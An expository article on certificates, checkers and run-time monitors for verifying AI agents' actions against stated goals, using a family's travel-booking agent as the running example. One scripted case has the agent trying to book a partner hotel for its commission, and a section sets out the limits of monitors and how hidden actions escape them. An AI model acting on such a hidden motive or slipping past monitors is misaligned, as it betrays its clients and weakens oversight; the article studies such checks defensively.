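# Justifying AI agents' actions with certificates and explanations that can be checked against stated goals

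## Certificates, checkers and specifications

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. The term covers planning programs that compute a route for a robot and language models that call tools, meaning software that can send an email, pay a bill or book a room. People who delegate work to an agent often cannot follow how it reached a choice, and if another company runs it, they may be unable to inspect it at all. Computer scientists faced a similar problem with ordinary software decades ago. One of their solutions was to have a program supply, along with its result, an object that a second party can check against a written statement of what the result must satisfy.

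*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. Total spending must stay within 2,000 euros, fees included, and every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Suppose the agent proposes a room for 900 euros. The family could repeat the search, but then there would be little point in delegating it. They could take the agency's word, but the agency may earn a commission from a partner hotel. Or they could ask for the itemised total and the recorded rating and compare both with their terms, which takes a minute however long the search took.

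An action is a single step, such as one booking. A trace is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run of the agent, which in the travel example includes the searches, the ratings returned and the payments. The agent follows a decision rule to choose an action in each situation (researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, call this rule a policy). A specification states what the agent must achieve or respect, precisely enough to test an action, a trace or a decision rule against it. "At most 2,000 euros, fees included" is a specification, but "a hotel that suits the family" only becomes one when somebody fixes a procedure for judging hotels. In the travel example, both parties agree in advance on a rating model and its prompt, and treat the resulting ratings as the truth.

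A certificate is an object that accompanies a claim and lets a checker confirm the claim without trusting whoever made it. The checker is the procedure that accepts or rejects the certificate. Namjoshi and Zuck define these terms formally in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. Let *x* be an input, *y* an output and *w* a certificate. The specification is a set ψ of acceptable pairs (*x*, *y*), and the checker is a function *V* that returns true or false for each triple (*x*, *y*, *w*).

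- The checker is **sound** if, whenever *V*(*x*, *y*, *w*) is true, the pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to ψ. No certificate, however cleverly made, gets a false claim accepted.
- The scheme is **complete** if, for every pair (*x*, *y*) in ψ, some *w* exists that makes *V*(*x*, *y*, *w*) true. Every true claim has a certificate.

Soundness is essential. Completeness is also desirable, since a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. But even a complete scheme does not guarantee that anyone can find the certificate. For example, the number of steps a program takes to halt is a certificate that it halts, and a checker can verify this by running the program for that many steps. No general method computes that number, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

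The trusted base is everything that must be correct before a user can rely on an accepted certificate. It includes the checker, the machine that runs it and any theorem on which the checker relies. For the family it also includes the records of prices and ratings, since correct arithmetic on a false price does not establish the actual bill. Namjoshi and Zuck concede that a fully trustworthy base is hard to imagine, because the theorem-proving tools on which many checkers rely have bugs. As a partial remedy, a cautious user can run the same certificate through several independent checkers, because by definition its validity depends on the specification and not on the program that produced the answer.

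### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose an algorithm outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. The checker first divides and finds that 252 = 18·14 and 198 = 18·11, so 18 is a common divisor. It then multiplies and finds that 1,008 − 990 = 18, so the equation holds.

These two facts prove the claim. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 and 5·198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot exceed 18. Since 18 is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) states the general lemma: if *g* divides *a* and *b*, and *g* = *xa* + *yb* for some integers *x* and *y*, then *g* is their greatest common divisor.

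Both halves of the check are necessary. 6 divides both 252 and 198, but no integers *x* and *y* give 252*x* + 198*y* = 6, because every such sum is a multiple of 18. 36 can be written as such a sum, 8·252 − 10·198, but it fails the check because it does not divide 198.

The multipliers 4 and −5 come from the extended Euclidean algorithm, which keeps track of its divisions. It computes 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3·54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36. Working backwards, 18 = 54 − 36 = 4·54 − 198 = 4·252 − 5·198. The person who checks the answer needs only the short argument about *d*. They don't need these calculations or the theorem that suitable multipliers always exist, which makes the scheme complete. The proof would be just as good if a buggy or malicious program had produced the same three numbers.

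Finding a greatest common divisor is quick, so this example shows the logic of certificates better than the saving. The saving is clearer in LEDA, a software library for problems about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting edges. One LEDA module finds a largest possible matching, a set of edges no two of which share a point. The module has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26. The certificate is a labelling of the points from which the checker computes an upper limit on the size of any matching. If the proposed matching reaches that limit, no larger one exists. For the module that tests whether a graph is planar (whether it can be drawn on paper without crossing edges), McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for the module and 130 for the checkers. Line counts are a rough measure, and they mainly indicate how likely the checker is to be correct. They do not measure running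 time, and producing certificates slows the planarity program by a factor between 2 and 10.

McConnell and colleagues require a certificate to be easy to check and to come with a simple proof that acceptance by the checker implies correctness. They use the second condition to rule out the complete record of a program's computation. A checker can replay the record step by step and confirm that the program produced this output, but the user would still face the original problem of proving the program correct before concluding that the output is right. A log of everything an agent did while it searched for hotels has the same weakness. It can establish what happened, but it can't establish that the booking meets the terms unless it contains the facts on which those terms depend.

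McConnell and colleagues give two further cautions that also apply to agents. First, the checker must work from the original input, because a program that can alter the input could get approval for an answer to a different question. The family's checker should therefore read the 2,000-euro limit from the family's own copy of the terms, not from the agent's summary. Second, a certificate may depend on a precondition that the checker does not verify. For example, two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger than a given number, prove that the number is missing from a list only if the list is sorted. The checker does not check that the list is sorted, because that would take far longer than the search. It therefore establishes only that either the list was out of order or the answer is right.

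### From graph software to access requests

The practice is older than computers. McConnell and colleagues trace it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication, and they count the extended Euclidean algorithm as an early example. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of programs that check other programs' work, though their checkers were probabilistic and mostly worked with unmodified programs, which did not have to produce a certificate.

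LEDA's developers adopted certificates after finding a bug. In 1991 they added a planarity test based on a well-known and correct algorithm. Two years later a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who led the project, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the mistake, which was in the implementation, and concluded that a yes or no was not enough for this kind of question. The corrected program returns an embedding (in effect a drawing) if the answer is yes, and if the answer is no, a part of the graph that matches one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. In lecture slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn claims only that he and Näher were the first to make the idea a design principle for a large library, and he dates the name "certifying algorithm"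 to 2003.

Meanwhile other researchers had taken up a problem closer to that of the family and the agency, where the maker of the certificate may be hostile and not merely fallible. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), considered an operating system that receives a program from an untrusted source and must decide whether to run it. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the receiving system publishes a specification of safe behaviour, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out the procedure in detail:

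1. The receiver writes the safety rules and the conditions that must hold when the foreign program starts and when it returns.
2. From the program's instructions and these rules, a fixed procedure computes a logical statement, the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program is safe to run.
3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The receiver computes the statement again for itself, checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement, and only then runs the program.

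The repetition in step 4 prevents a supplier from choosing which statement to prove, and so from proving something true but irrelevant. Necula contrasts the scheme with digital signatures, which establish who produced a program, though a trusted person can still make errors or act maliciously. A proof makes the producer's identity irrelevant. Even if someone tampers with the program and the proof, the altered program is safe if it still passes the check. The receiver has to trust the proof-checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety rules.

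In *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) attached proofs to individual requests instead of programs. In their example, a client, Alice, wants to read a file on a server, Bob. Bob's recorded assumptions are that Charlie is a trusted authority on who owns which cryptographic key, that a particular key belongs to Charlie, and that Alice may read the file. Alice sends her signed request along with a certificate signed by Charlie confirming that her key is hers, and with a proof that these facts together imply permission. Bob verifies the two signatures and the steps of the proof.

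Appel and Felten wanted a logic expressive enough for different organisations to define their own notions of delegation and authority. No general procedure can decide whether a request follows from the rules in such a logic, but checking a proof is simple. Alice, who wants access, therefore has to find the proof, and the server only has to check it. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built a working access-control system for the web on this principle, as an extension to a standard web server. In the proposal of Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent must likewise supply a proof with each call to a tool.

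### One proof for all runs, or a certificate for each

Verifying a program in the classical sense means proving that its output meets the specification for every input, while certifying a run means showing this only for the input at hand. Namjoshi and Zuck call a program self-certifying if it produces a certificate on every execution. They describe the approach as a "selfish" kind of verification because it covers only the runs that occur.

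Proving a program correct can take far more work than making it certify its own results. One example is a step that compilers use to restructure a program before optimising it. A proof that one 1,000-line implementation of this step is always correct took roughly 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert work. In another project, programmers made a 1,000-line implementation self-certifying in three person-weeks, with 200 additional lines. The full proof gives a stronger guarantee, because it covers every future input, whereas self-certification guarantees only that any result the checker accepts is correct. It does not guarantee how often the checker will accept. If the checker rejects a result, the user knows that the output or the certificate is faulty but still has no verified answer.

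Proof-carrying code counts as full verification, even though the proof travels with the program. The receiver checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further tests. Similarly, a certificate for an agent can cover its whole decision rule or a single action. A certificate for the whole rule covers every situation that the specification describes, including those that have not yet arisen, but somebody has to analyse the rule to produce it, which is very hard when the rule is a large language model. A certificate for a single action does not cover the rest of the agent's behaviour, but it can work even when nobody understands the agent.

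Timing also matters more for agents than for library functions. A user can recompute a wrong divisor after a checker rejects it, but if the checker rejects a hotel booking after the payment has gone through, the family has already lost money. Certifying single actions protects people from irreversible harm only if the check comes before the action and the agent cannot bypass it.

### Three questions in the word "justify"

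A family that asks the agent to justify its booking could be asking whether the booking meets the terms, why the agent chose that hotel, or whether the terms were the right ones. Each question requires different evidence, and an agent can answer one perfectly without answering the others.

A certificate addresses whether an action meets the specification. An argument that the action does so is a justification, and its validity does not depend on why the agent chose the action. Similarly, 4·252 − 5·198 = 18 proves the same thing whether it was found by Euclid's method or by a lucky guess.

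An explanation of an agent's action identifies what caused the agent to choose it. Ciliberto and colleagues include a scripted session in which the agent tries to book the agency's partner hotel because it pays a commission. The check blocks the booking only because no qualifying rating is on record. If the hotel had held a rating of 7, the same booking with the same motive would have passed, and correctly so under the contract. Because the check doesn't depend on motive, a client who only wants the terms kept can deal with an agent they have no reason to trust. But this is a drawback for anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do when the terms allow more than one action. Finding the agent's real reasons takes other methods.

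A checker that takes the specification as given cannot test whether it is the right one. Ciliberto and colleagues write that enforcing a contract's clauses cannot repair an agreement that has the wrong terms. The terms on budget and rating, for example, would allow a well-reviewed hotel two hours from where the family needs to be. Sorting a list is a simpler example of the same problem. A checker that tests only whether the output is in order will accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of any list, because the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. This is easy to fix because everyone knows what sorting means. The program can supply as its certificate a table of each output element's position in the input, which the checker can verify in one pass. For many tasks people would like to give an agent, nobody has a comparably complete statement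 of what they want. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify machine-learning models when the specification is imprecise or incomplete.

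## What different kinds of goal require a certificate to show

The family in the travel example set limits that a checker could compare with a receipt, but many goals are harder to check. "Never pay before we approve" concerns the order of events. "Find the cheapest room" concerns rooms the agent did not book, and "don't let the hotel learn our budget" concerns what the agent would have done with a different budget. What a certificate must contain depends on the form of the goal, and for some goals no record of a single run is enough.

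### Conditions on states

The simplest goals pair a precondition, which must hold before an action, with a postcondition, which must hold after it. For a 900-euro hotel payment, the precondition could be that the family has approved the booking and has at least 900 euros left. The postcondition could be that the family has a reservation and that its remaining budget has fallen by exactly 900 euros. The certificate must give evidence that the precondition holds now, and an argument that taking the action in any state where it holds leads to a state where the postcondition holds. That argument usually relies on an assumption about the outside world, such as that the booking site reserves a room whenever it accepts a payment.

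An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the agent can reach, such as "total spending is at most 2,000 euros". There are usually too many reachable states to list, so the proof works by induction. It shows that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it.

The certificate often has to supply a stronger condition than the goal itself. Suppose the agent commits to bookings first and pays later, and it accepts a new commitment only if the money spent, the money already committed and the new price together stay within 2,000 euros. Spending will never exceed the limit, but "spent ≤ 2,000" fails the induction. A state with 1,900 euros spent and 500 committed satisfies this condition, and paying the 500 then brings spending to 2,400. The agent never reaches that state, but the condition doesn't rule it out.

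The condition "spent + committed ≤ 2,000" passes because the agent's own test keeps it true whenever the agent makes a commitment, and a payment only moves money from "committed" to "spent", leaving the total unchanged. A certificate for the spending limit contains this stronger condition. Finding the right condition can take ingenuity, but the checker needs only routine checks to confirm that it holds at the start, that each kind of step preserves it and that it implies the goal.

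### Goals about the order of events

Linear temporal logic is a notation for conditions on a whole trace. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* happens, or for ever if *q* never happens. Two common goals look like this:

- **Never pay before approval:** ¬pay W approve
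- **Every request is eventually answered:** □(request → ◇answer)

The trace *ask, pay, approve* violates the approval formula. Nothing that happens after the payment can repair the violation, so a checker can reject the trace after two steps. One approval satisfies the formula for all later payments, so a family that wants to approve each payment separately needs a different formula.

No finite trace refutes the answer formula, because an agent that has ignored a request for a thousand steps could still answer it at the next step.

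*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns this difference into two definitions. It treats a property as a set of infinite traces, and it treats a run that ends as repeating its last state forever.

- A property is a **safety** property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Informally, something bad never happens.
- A property is a **liveness** property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. Informally, something good eventually happens.

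Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "book a room within the budget" combines the safety property "never exceed the budget" with the liveness property "eventually book a room". An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property, so a certificate of safety alone doesn't show that the agent will do useful work.

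The two kinds of property also need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, as in the spending example. A liveness proof uses a quantity that falls as the agent works and cannot fall for ever. Suppose the agent has a shortlist of 12 hotels, crosses one off after each enquiry, and reports to the family when it finds a room or the list is empty. The number of hotels left falls by one with each enquiry and cannot go below zero, so the family hears back after at most 12 enquiries. The certificate consists of this quantity and a proof that each enquiry lowers it. The proof holds only if every enquiry ends, so the agent must stop waiting for a hotel that never replies.

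Adding a deadline can turn a liveness goal into a safety goal. "Answer every request within ten steps" is a safety property, because ten steps without an answer are enough to show that the agent has violated it.

The terms in a formula may refer to the world or to the agent's beliefs about it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) used beliefs in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, which verifies decision-making programs for satellites, rescue robots and cruise control. They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. This lets them test the program against every combination of incoming information without modelling the physical world. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their external effects. A travel-booking agent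 with a false belief about a price could satisfy such a formula and still overspend.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

One way to control an agent is to check each action just before it runs. Fred Schneider worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that observe the steps of a running program and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has to work under three restrictions:

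1. It observes one run, so it must judge that run without comparing it with others the program might have produced.
2. It has no information about the future. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program may stop first.
3. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Any rule enforceable under these restrictions is a safety property. Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can do nothing.

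Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor cannot enforce "nobody waits more than 60 seconds", because time keeps passing after it halts the program. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program also stops the count. But a ten-step limit doesn't guarantee that a family waiting for an answer will get one, because the monitor could keep the rule by halting the agent at step nine.

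Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only halt a program. Later researchers proved that monitors which can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules beyond safety. Schneider also excludes tools that analyse a program before it runs, because they use information about all its possible runs. A proof about an agent's whole decision rule can therefore establish liveness, which a halting monitor cannot do.

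Even within these limits, a monitor depends on a correct list of events. The rule "send no message after reading a file" works only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be hidden deep in the system. The problem is especially serious for a language model that can write and run its own code.

A monitor that reports on a run without stopping it needs three verdicts, which *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) calls true, false and inconclusive. The verdict on the approval formula becomes true if an approval comes first and false if a payment does. The verdict on the answer formula always stays inconclusive, because an open request may still get an answer, and after every answer a new request may go unanswered.

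### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden trace

A monitor can fail to enforce even a simple safety property if it checks each action in isolation. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) gives the example of a protected database table that each authenticated user may query up to five times within a set period. If an agent makes six queries in that period, each one passes the authorization check, but the six together exceed the limit.

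Their financial example works the same way. One rule permits any single order that puts at most 10% of a portfolio into one sector, and another caps the sector at 20%. Three orders of 10% each are permitted individually, but together they put 30% of the portfolio into the sector. Both examples are constructed, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

The certifier therefore has to keep a record of the relevant history. Before approving a query, it should get the number of earlier queries in the period from its own records, not from the agent. Once the count is part of the state, the budget becomes an ordinary invariant, "count ≤ 5", and each query gets the precondition "count ≤ 4", which the sixth query fails. Yanglet and colleagues, who want a separate component to certify a proposed trace before anything runs, state the general principle that a certifier can only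 certify properties that its memory can distinguish.

Someone still has to decide what to count. The budget in the example applies to each user separately, so two agents with separate identities could together make ten queries without exceeding it.

### Bounds on probability and average cost

Some goals concern all of an agent's runs taken together. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) compare two promises a service provider might make. A promise that the mean response time will be under one second in each run can be checked one run at a time, but a promise about the mean over all runs cannot, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

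A limit on the average cost of trips is a different goal from a limit on the cost of every trip. Suppose the travel agency promises an average of at most 1,500 euros per trip. If 99 trips cost 1,000 euros each and one costs 6,000, the average is 1,050 and the agency has kept its promise, even though one family has paid three times the 2,000 euros it was willing to spend. A receipt from one trip can't show whether the agency met the limit on the average.

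A certificate for such a goal needs a model that gives the probability of each outcome of the agent's actions. It also needs numerical bounds on the probability or cost from each state, which a checker can compare with the model using the methods in the next section. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate.

Test runs offer weaker evidence, because even a long series of successes does not prove a bound on the failure rate. If 300 independent trips pass without a failure, a statistician can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that future trips resemble the tested ones.

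### Optimality and the actions not taken

A receipt for 900 euros and a recorded rating of 7 prove that a room meets the family's terms. To show that it is the cheapest such room, a certificate also needs evidence about every other room the agent could have booked.

The agent could list all the cheaper rooms, each with a rating below 7. But the checker would have to trust that the list is complete, and a dishonest agency could leave out the one room that undercuts its partner hotel.

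A bound that covers all the alternatives at once is often shorter than a check of each one. Suppose the family needs five nights and a trusted price register shows that no hotel with a sufficient rating charges less than 180 euros a night. No qualifying stay can cost less than 900 euros, so the agent's 900-euro choice is optimal. If the lowest rate in the register were 170 euros, the bound would be 850 euros, and the certificate would prove only that the agent's choice was within 50 euros of the best possible price. The labelling that certifies a largest matching in LEDA provides a bound of this kind.

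Choices that affect later choices are harder to certify. A cheap flight may arrive too late for the cheap hotel, so the certificate has to bound the best outcome that could have followed each rejected option. The claim that an action is best also has no clear meaning until somebody states which actions count, because a language model can write any message and combine its tools in countless ways.

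An optimal action may still be forbidden. Yanglet and colleagues describe a portfolio that maximises return under the usual risk limits but breaks a regulator's rule on concentrated borrowing. A proof that the portfolio is optimal would be valid even though the rule forbids the trade.

### Secrecy and other comparisons between traces

Suppose the family tells the agent its 2,000-euro limit and asks it to keep the figure from hotels. The agent offers a hotel 900 euros. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have offered with a different limit. If it would have offered 900 euros whatever the limit, the hotel learns nothing. If it always offers 45% of the limit, it would have offered 1,350 euros with a limit of 3,000, and a hotel that knows the pattern can work out the limit. The trace with the 900-euro offer is the same in both cases.

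Clarkson and Schneider call such goals hyperproperties. A property in the earlier sense is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. Secrecy is the standard example, but Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that robustness also requires comparing runs. Formulas in linear temporal logic refer to one trace at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several at once.

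For some forms of secrecy, two finite traces are enough to prove a violation. The traces start out differing only in the secret, but an outsider observes different behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider show how to prove that no such pair exists. The prover considers two copies of the system running side by side and looks for an invariant of the pair, for example "both copies have sent the hotel the same messages so far". The certificate contains this invariant, and the checker tests it step by step like any other invariant. The method extends to violations that involve any fixed number of traces, though Clarkson and Schneider had no complete method for all hyperproperties.

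This kind of proof needs access to the agent's decision rule, because it depends on what the agent would do if the secret were different. A monitor that observes only actions can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing to hotels after reading the budget". This rule protects the secret but also blocks harmless messages.

Restricting an agent's behaviour can damage secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If a designer restricts the system to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, although every remaining run was possible before. Removing runs never breaks a safety property such as a spending limit, but a filter that removes them may still need a separate check for secrecy.

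### Goals written in prose

AI companies also state goals for their models in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. A person or another language model has to read both the document and a response to judge whether the response follows it.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model judges agree on such decisions. Language models wrote over 410,000 requests, each designed to force a choice between two values. In one, the user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. For the compliance test, five OpenAI models answered a sample of the requests. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full Model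 Spec, the request and the response, and labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% as problematic (non-compliant or ambiguous), Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.39% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.84% |

The average agreement was about 72%, but judges who marked responses at random at the same overall rate would agree about 52% of the time. The three judges therefore achieved about 20 of the 48 percentage points possible above chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures this ratio, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

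The failure rate also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the requests on which the five OpenAI models differed most, all five responses failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object to each response, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they read to different interpretations of the document rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In other cases, the document's principles conflict. Refusing may violate the instruction to assume users have good intentions, while answering may violate a safety restriction. If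 every possible response breaks some clause, no sound checker can accept any certificate of compliance.

The requests were designed to create conflicts, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. The judges were models from 2025, and one of them, o3, judged its own responses as well as those of other models. Newer judges may agree more, but that would not make their judgments sound, since several models can share the same misreading.

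People who need a definite answer can choose one judge and a fixed prompt in advance, as the family and the agency do for hotel ratings. A certificate can then show that this judge returned "compliant" for this response. The judge becomes part of the trusted base, so anyone who relies on the certificate also relies on the judge's reading of the document.

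## Certificates for an agent's whole decision rule

A receipt can show that one booking met the family's terms, but a family that lets an agent book trips unattended also cares about future bookings. A certificate for the agent's whole decision rule covers those too. Producing one requires a description of the situations the agent can face and the possible results of each action, usually in the form of a Markov decision process.

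### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′. For each state and available action, these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters, such as the money already spent. A decision rule picks one action in each state, and the next state is then random, with probabilities given by *P*.

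Suppose a car at a start point can take a short road, take a long road, or wait. The short road gets it to the goal with probability 0.90 and the long road with probability 0.99. If it takes a road and doesn't reach the goal, it crashes. Waiting leaves it where it is. The run ends when the car reaches the goal or crashes.

The rule "take the long road" succeeds with probability 0.99, "take the short road" succeeds with probability 0.90, and "always wait" never succeeds. Comparing the three shows that 0.99 is the best possible here. With 30 states and three actions in each, there would be about 200 trillion rules to compare, but a certificate lets the checker go through the states one at a time instead.

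### Invariants, ranking functions and barriers

An inductive invariant works for a decision rule as it did for the spending limit, except that every possible outcome of the agent's actions must preserve it. One can write it as a set of states that the agent never leaves. For "always wait", the set containing only the start state is an invariant, which proves that the agent never crashes under this rule. "Take the long road" has no invariant that excludes the crash, because one journey in a hundred ends in one. Invariants don't account for probability, so they can only prove that an outcome is impossible.

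A ranking function assigns each state a whole number, its rank, with 0 at the goal. In the hotel search, the rank was the length of the shortlist, which fell with every enquiry. When chance is involved, the chosen action in each non-goal state only needs at least one possible outcome with a lower rank. Suppose a payment goes through half the time and otherwise the agent tries again. The state before payment has rank 1 and the state after it has rank 0. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the probability of failing for ever is zero.

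The same argument works in general. If every state has a rank of at most *N*, the agent has at least some fixed probability *p* of reaching the goal within *N* steps from any state. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after *k* such periods is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. If only some states have a finite rank, the function proves only that the agent has some chance of reaching the goal from those states.

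Barrier functions handle states that vary continuously, such as position and speed. A barrier function *B* assigns a number to each state and must meet three conditions:

- *B* is zero or positive at every starting state.
- *B* is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is exactly zero, the motion under the agent's decision rule makes *B* rise.

The agent could reach an unsafe state only by bringing *B* from zero or above to below zero. *B* changes continuously, so it would have to equal zero at some last moment before turning negative. *B* could not be rising at that moment, which contradicts the third condition.

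### Bounds on values, and the trouble with waiting

In the road example, the family might want proof that no rule reaches the goal with probability above 0.99. The certificate assigns a value to each state: 1 to the goal, 0 to the crash and 0.99 to the start. For each action at the start, the checker computes the expected value of the next state and confirms that it is at most 0.99.

| Action | Expected value of the next state |
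|---|---|
| Short road | 0.90 · 1 + 0.10 · 0 = 0.90 |
| Long road | 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99 |
| Wait | 1 · 0.99 = 0.99 |

Whatever the agent does, the expected value therefore never rises, so it is still at most 0.99 after any number of steps. The goal has value 1 and no state has a negative value, so the probability that the agent has reached the goal by then cannot exceed the expected value. This argument also covers rules that choose actions at random or depend on the past. A start value of 0.95 would fail the check because of the long road, while 0.995 would pass because it is a true, though looser, bound.

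Reversing the inequality does not prove a lower bound. The reversed test requires some action's expected value to be at least the value of the current state, so that the agent can keep the expected value from falling. A start value of 0.99 passes because of the long road. But a start value of 1 also passes, because "wait" leads back to the start with certainty and so has an expected value of 1. The test would then wrongly imply that the car can reach the goal with certainty. If the car always waits, the expected value never falls, but the car never reaches the goal.

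Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, remove the false proof by requiring a ranking function as well. Say that an action keeps the value of a state if its expected value is at least that state's value. A certificate for a lower bound then has to meet three conditions:

1. Every state other than the goal has an action that keeps its value.
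2. The rank of every such state is at least one more than the lowest rank that the agent can reach in one step with an action that keeps the value.
3. Every such state with a positive value has a finite rank.

With a start value of 1, only "wait" keeps the value. It leads back to the start, so the start's rank would have to be at least one more than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the checker rejects the certificate. With a start value of 0.99, the long road also keeps the value and can lead to the goal, which has rank 0, so the start gets rank 1 and the checker accepts the certificate. The crash may have an infinite rank because its value is 0.

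These conditions are sound because they define a rule under which the agent always takes an action that does not reduce the expected value and can lower the rank. By the ranking argument, the agent cannot stay forever in states of positive value without reaching the goal. In the long run, only the goal can contribute to the expected value, so the probability of reaching it is at least the value of the starting state.

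A checker can test a particular rule the same way by considering only the actions that rule picks. "Take the long road" passes with a value of 0.99, which, combined with the upper bound, proves that the rule is optimal. "Always wait" does not pass with any positive value.

Showing that every rule crashes with a probability of at most 0.10 doesn't require a ranking function. The values 0.10 for the start, 1 for the crash and 0 for the goal are enough, by the same reasoning as for the upper bound of 0.99. The asymmetry arises because waiting satisfies safety (avoiding the crash) but not liveness (reaching the goal).

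Average costs have a similar problem. Suppose each attempt at the payment costs one euro and half of them succeed. The expected total *c* then satisfies *c* = 1 + *c*/2, so it is two euros. But infinity also satisfies the equation, so a test that checked only the equation would wrongly accept infinity as a lower bound on the cost. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore accept an infinite value only with further evidence that the agent may miss the goal.

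### A verified checker and its benchmarks

Programs called model checkers already compute such probabilities, but they have bugs, and they round numbers in ways that can make a result wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues modified one of them, Storm, to output certificates. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their conditions are sound, and used that proof to generate a checker that uses exact fractions. The code that builds the model from its description and the code that reads the files remain unverified, so both belong to the trusted base. Chatterjee and colleagues also found bugs in their new code by checking the certificates while they were writing it.

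Rounding was the main practical difficulty. Fast algorithms approach the right values from below and from above, but ordinary rounding can put a value slightly on the wrong side of an inequality, which invalidates the certificate. It helped to always round in the safe direction and to change the values only part of the way at each step.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested two algorithms for producing certificates, one exact and one using rounded numbers, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. At least one of the two produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems, although the two groups of problems they describe, with 366 and 71 members, add up to 437. They left out standard problems for which Storm could not build the model within five minutes. Compared with solving a problem without a certificate, producing one typically took up to twice as long with the exact algorithm and 1.5 to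 4 times as long with the other. The computation usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for those with more than ten million. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states.

### Certificates that point to the part that matters

A checker may accept a list of 100,000 values, but the list gives a person little idea of why the claim holds. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) connects certificates to small parts of the model that are enough to establish the claim.

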